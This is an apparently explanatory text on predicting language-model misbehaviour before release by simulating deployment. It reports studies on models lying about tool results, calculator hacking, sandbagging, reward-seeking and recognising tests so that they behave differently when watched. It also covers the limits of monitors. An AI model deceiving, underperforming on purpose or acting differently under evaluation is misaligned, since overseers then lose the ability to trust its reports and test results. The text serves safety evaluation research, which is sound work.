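In the cases so far, developers mostly invented the variety themselves, such as fog on a road sign or a wrong suggestion added to a question. A company that already runs a chatbot can instead use what people typed into the previous version. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses an unreleased model to replay old conversations and counts how often the model misbehaves. This method, called deployment simulation, produces a forecast that OpenAI can compare with real use after the release, but it does not change the model as augmentation or noise would.

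The coverage bound from the first section also applies to tests. If the replayed conversations have the same mix as conversations after release, no input is more common in deployment than in the test, so C is 1. The misbehaviour rate in the test should then match the rate in deployment, provided the simulation runs the model as the live service would.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

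1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, write fixed grading instructions for each kind, and have another model count the replies that show it. The share of such replies is the forecast.
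5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

This is a form of open-loop evaluation because the new model writes only one reply, which never affects what the user writes next. Open-loop evaluation favored the wrong driving model in the ChauffeurNet experiments. However, Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

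The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

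### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The difficult prompts test only for harmful content. When the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were about extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so those prompts could not predict any change. When smaller changes also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 84%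 of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the larger of the forecast and actual rates was a median of 1.5 times the smaller. A typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would therefore be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

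| Misbehavior | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it by running their automated search on a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behavior was fairly common.

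Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, hardly better than the previous model's rates, at about 0.87.

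The simulation did not beat the assumption of no change overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with a rule they had chosen in advance. For a forecast rate p and an actual rate r,

score = −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and the rule gives common behaviors more weight. A threefold error about a behavior that occurs in 300 of 100,000 replies adds about 100 times as much to the score as the same error about one that occurs in 3. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories. Its average was slightly worse, but would have been better without its poor forecast for false statements. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Assuming no change is hard to beat when little changes, but developers can't use it to foresee a new problem.

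The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates. The simulation's rate forecasts still beat those estimates in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers do not treat this as confirming their hypothesis.

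### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Let A be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, B the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and P the actual rate. Then

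A/P = (A/B) × (B/P)

The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures the effect of the simulated environment. With made-up rates of A = 12, B = 10 and P = 30, the factors are 1.2 and 0.33. The change in conversations alone would make the forecast 20% too high, but the two effects together make it too low by a factor of 2.5.

For GPT-5.4, the environment (the tools available to the model and the software that runs it) caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the error came from running the model through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem. Web search results change from week to week, and a model that receives an unrealistic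 result may lie about it more or less often than it would in real use.

Users' requests seem to have changed less between these models, which OpenAI released only months apart. Even so, the typical misbehavior rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may partly explain this. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

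### Why models can recognize a test

Real conversations also have the advantage of looking less like tests than invented ones do. This matters because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell, or its habit of saying, that someone is testing it. The artificial dilemmas in some safety training raise the same concern, since a model may recognize them as tests.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations it takes for tests and in 2% of the others. If a is the share it takes for tests, then

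measured rate = a × 0.1% + (1 − a) × 2%

On a test that the model recognizes 99% of the time, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.12%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time, the rate is 1.9%, about 16 times as high. Adding more test questions of the same kind would not reduce the difference.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model to classify finished conversations as tests or real use. They also had monitors search its written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade it.

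| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76.0% |

The ordinary tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to save a program as "solution.py". Some real users also asked the chatbot homework questions or informally tested its abilities, which probably explains many of the cases where the model classified a real conversation as a test.

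According to a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a model can also suspect that it is being tested when tools return errors or files change unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulations. A model could therefore recognise a simulation with unrealistic tools even if every user message in it is real.

The close match in the table comes from using GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. In a test before release, an older model will have written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that which model wrote a conversation affected how much the conversation seemed like a test to other models, even after they regenerated up to the last nine messages. The clearest differences were between Claude models and those from OpenAI and Google, so the effect may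 be smaller between successive models from the same company.

Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. Invented tests may therefore become less informative as models improve.

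A model can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found a signal in the internal values of each that separated the two. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. Counting these mentions can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model has information that it is in a test.

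### Whether recognition changes behavior

The evidence that models can recognize tests is stronger than the evidence about what they do as a result. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened the internal signal in four of the models, they generally mentioned being tested more often. This shows that the signal can affect what a model writes, but not that it makes the model behave better. In the OpenAI experiments, monitors judged that awareness of testing influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. That judgement relies on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out causes of its behaviour.

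*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models may misbehave because they expect researchers to find it interesting. In the paper's experiments, models told that they were serving real users still classified between 15% and 55% of conversations as tests. A common fear is that a model with harmful goals will hide them during a test, but a model that did so whenever it suspected one should have behaved well in many of these conversations. Baek and colleagues therefore argue that misbehavior under such instructions is weak evidence of hidden goals.

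The researchers acknowledge that a calculating model might not act on every suspicion, especially if its instructions say that it is talking to real users. They examined one model's internal features but could not tell which of the two explanations was correct. Under either one, the test result would be a poor forecast. A model that hides its goals would look safer in tests than in use, while one that performs for researchers could look more dangerous.

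The two ideas also overlap with reward-seeking, because a model trying to please a grader has a reason to work out whether there is one. In one example from OpenAI, a model reasoned about which answer to a board would earn the highest reward, and used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably.

Evaluation awareness has already limited what outside testers can conclude. Heidari and colleagues report that one tester declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, but concluded, according to Transformer, that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

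A model might also deliberately score low on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found that adding random noise to a model's weights can expose this, apparently by disrupting the underperformance before it destroys the ability. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it. For Mistral Large, this ratio was 1.52 after the model read a note saying that a high mathematics score would prevent its release, and 1.08 when the note warned against a low score. The method did less well in a later test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where models trained to underperform had an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where they did so and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. It could not reliably distinguish deliberate low scores from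 ordinary failures to bring out a model's full ability.

### New uses and rare disasters

Replayed conversations contain only what people asked an earlier model to do. If a new model can control a laboratory robot and the old one could not, the sample has no requests of that kind, and no finite C exists for them. The season, world events and new connections to other software can also change the mix of conversations.

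Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance, so researchers outside OpenAI could use WildChat for rough estimates.

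The forecasts were much worse for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report raw errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of this misbehavior than for the other kinds. A few rates close to zero could inflate that figure, but the errors were also significantly larger on a measure that accounts for small samples.

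Rare failures are difficult to find even if people keep using the chatbot in the same way. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing one. If that sample contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, at 95% confidence. A service with a billion conversations could therefore have up to about 3,000 disasters.

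Developers could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose risky requests make up 1% of real use and half of the sample. If the model fails in 0.2% of the risky requests and never in the rest, its failure rate is 0.1% in the sample and 0.01 × 0.2% = 0.002% after correction. This method requires developers to know which requests are risky, and it does not help with uses missing from the old conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tests designed to provoke rare failures.

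### Long tasks with tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result can depend on files the agent changed earlier. To test an unreleased model, OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Access to live systems would make the test realistic, but the model being tested could leak data or damage those systems.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They let the simulating model consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated work and asked which was real. It picked the simulated work as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate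 of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two apart, though a more capable model still might.

When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the misbehavior rates were similar to the real ones. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but do not report how that forecast compared with GPT-5.5's later use.

Other companies use simpler versions for narrower purposes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. Any tool that would change a real account returns an invented response instead. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have revealed failed tool calls. The bank uses them to screen out faulty versions, but relies on results from real customers to decide what to deploy.

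By September 2026, OpenAI was using simulated coding work in its safety assessment of GPT-6 Astra. In more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehavior as in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Many of the graders in the earlier chat study relied on a model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty. If the coding graders do too, some of the apparent drop could be misbehavior they no longer detect. Using the same graders to check the forecast after release would not reveal this, because they would miss the same kinds of misbehavior in real use.
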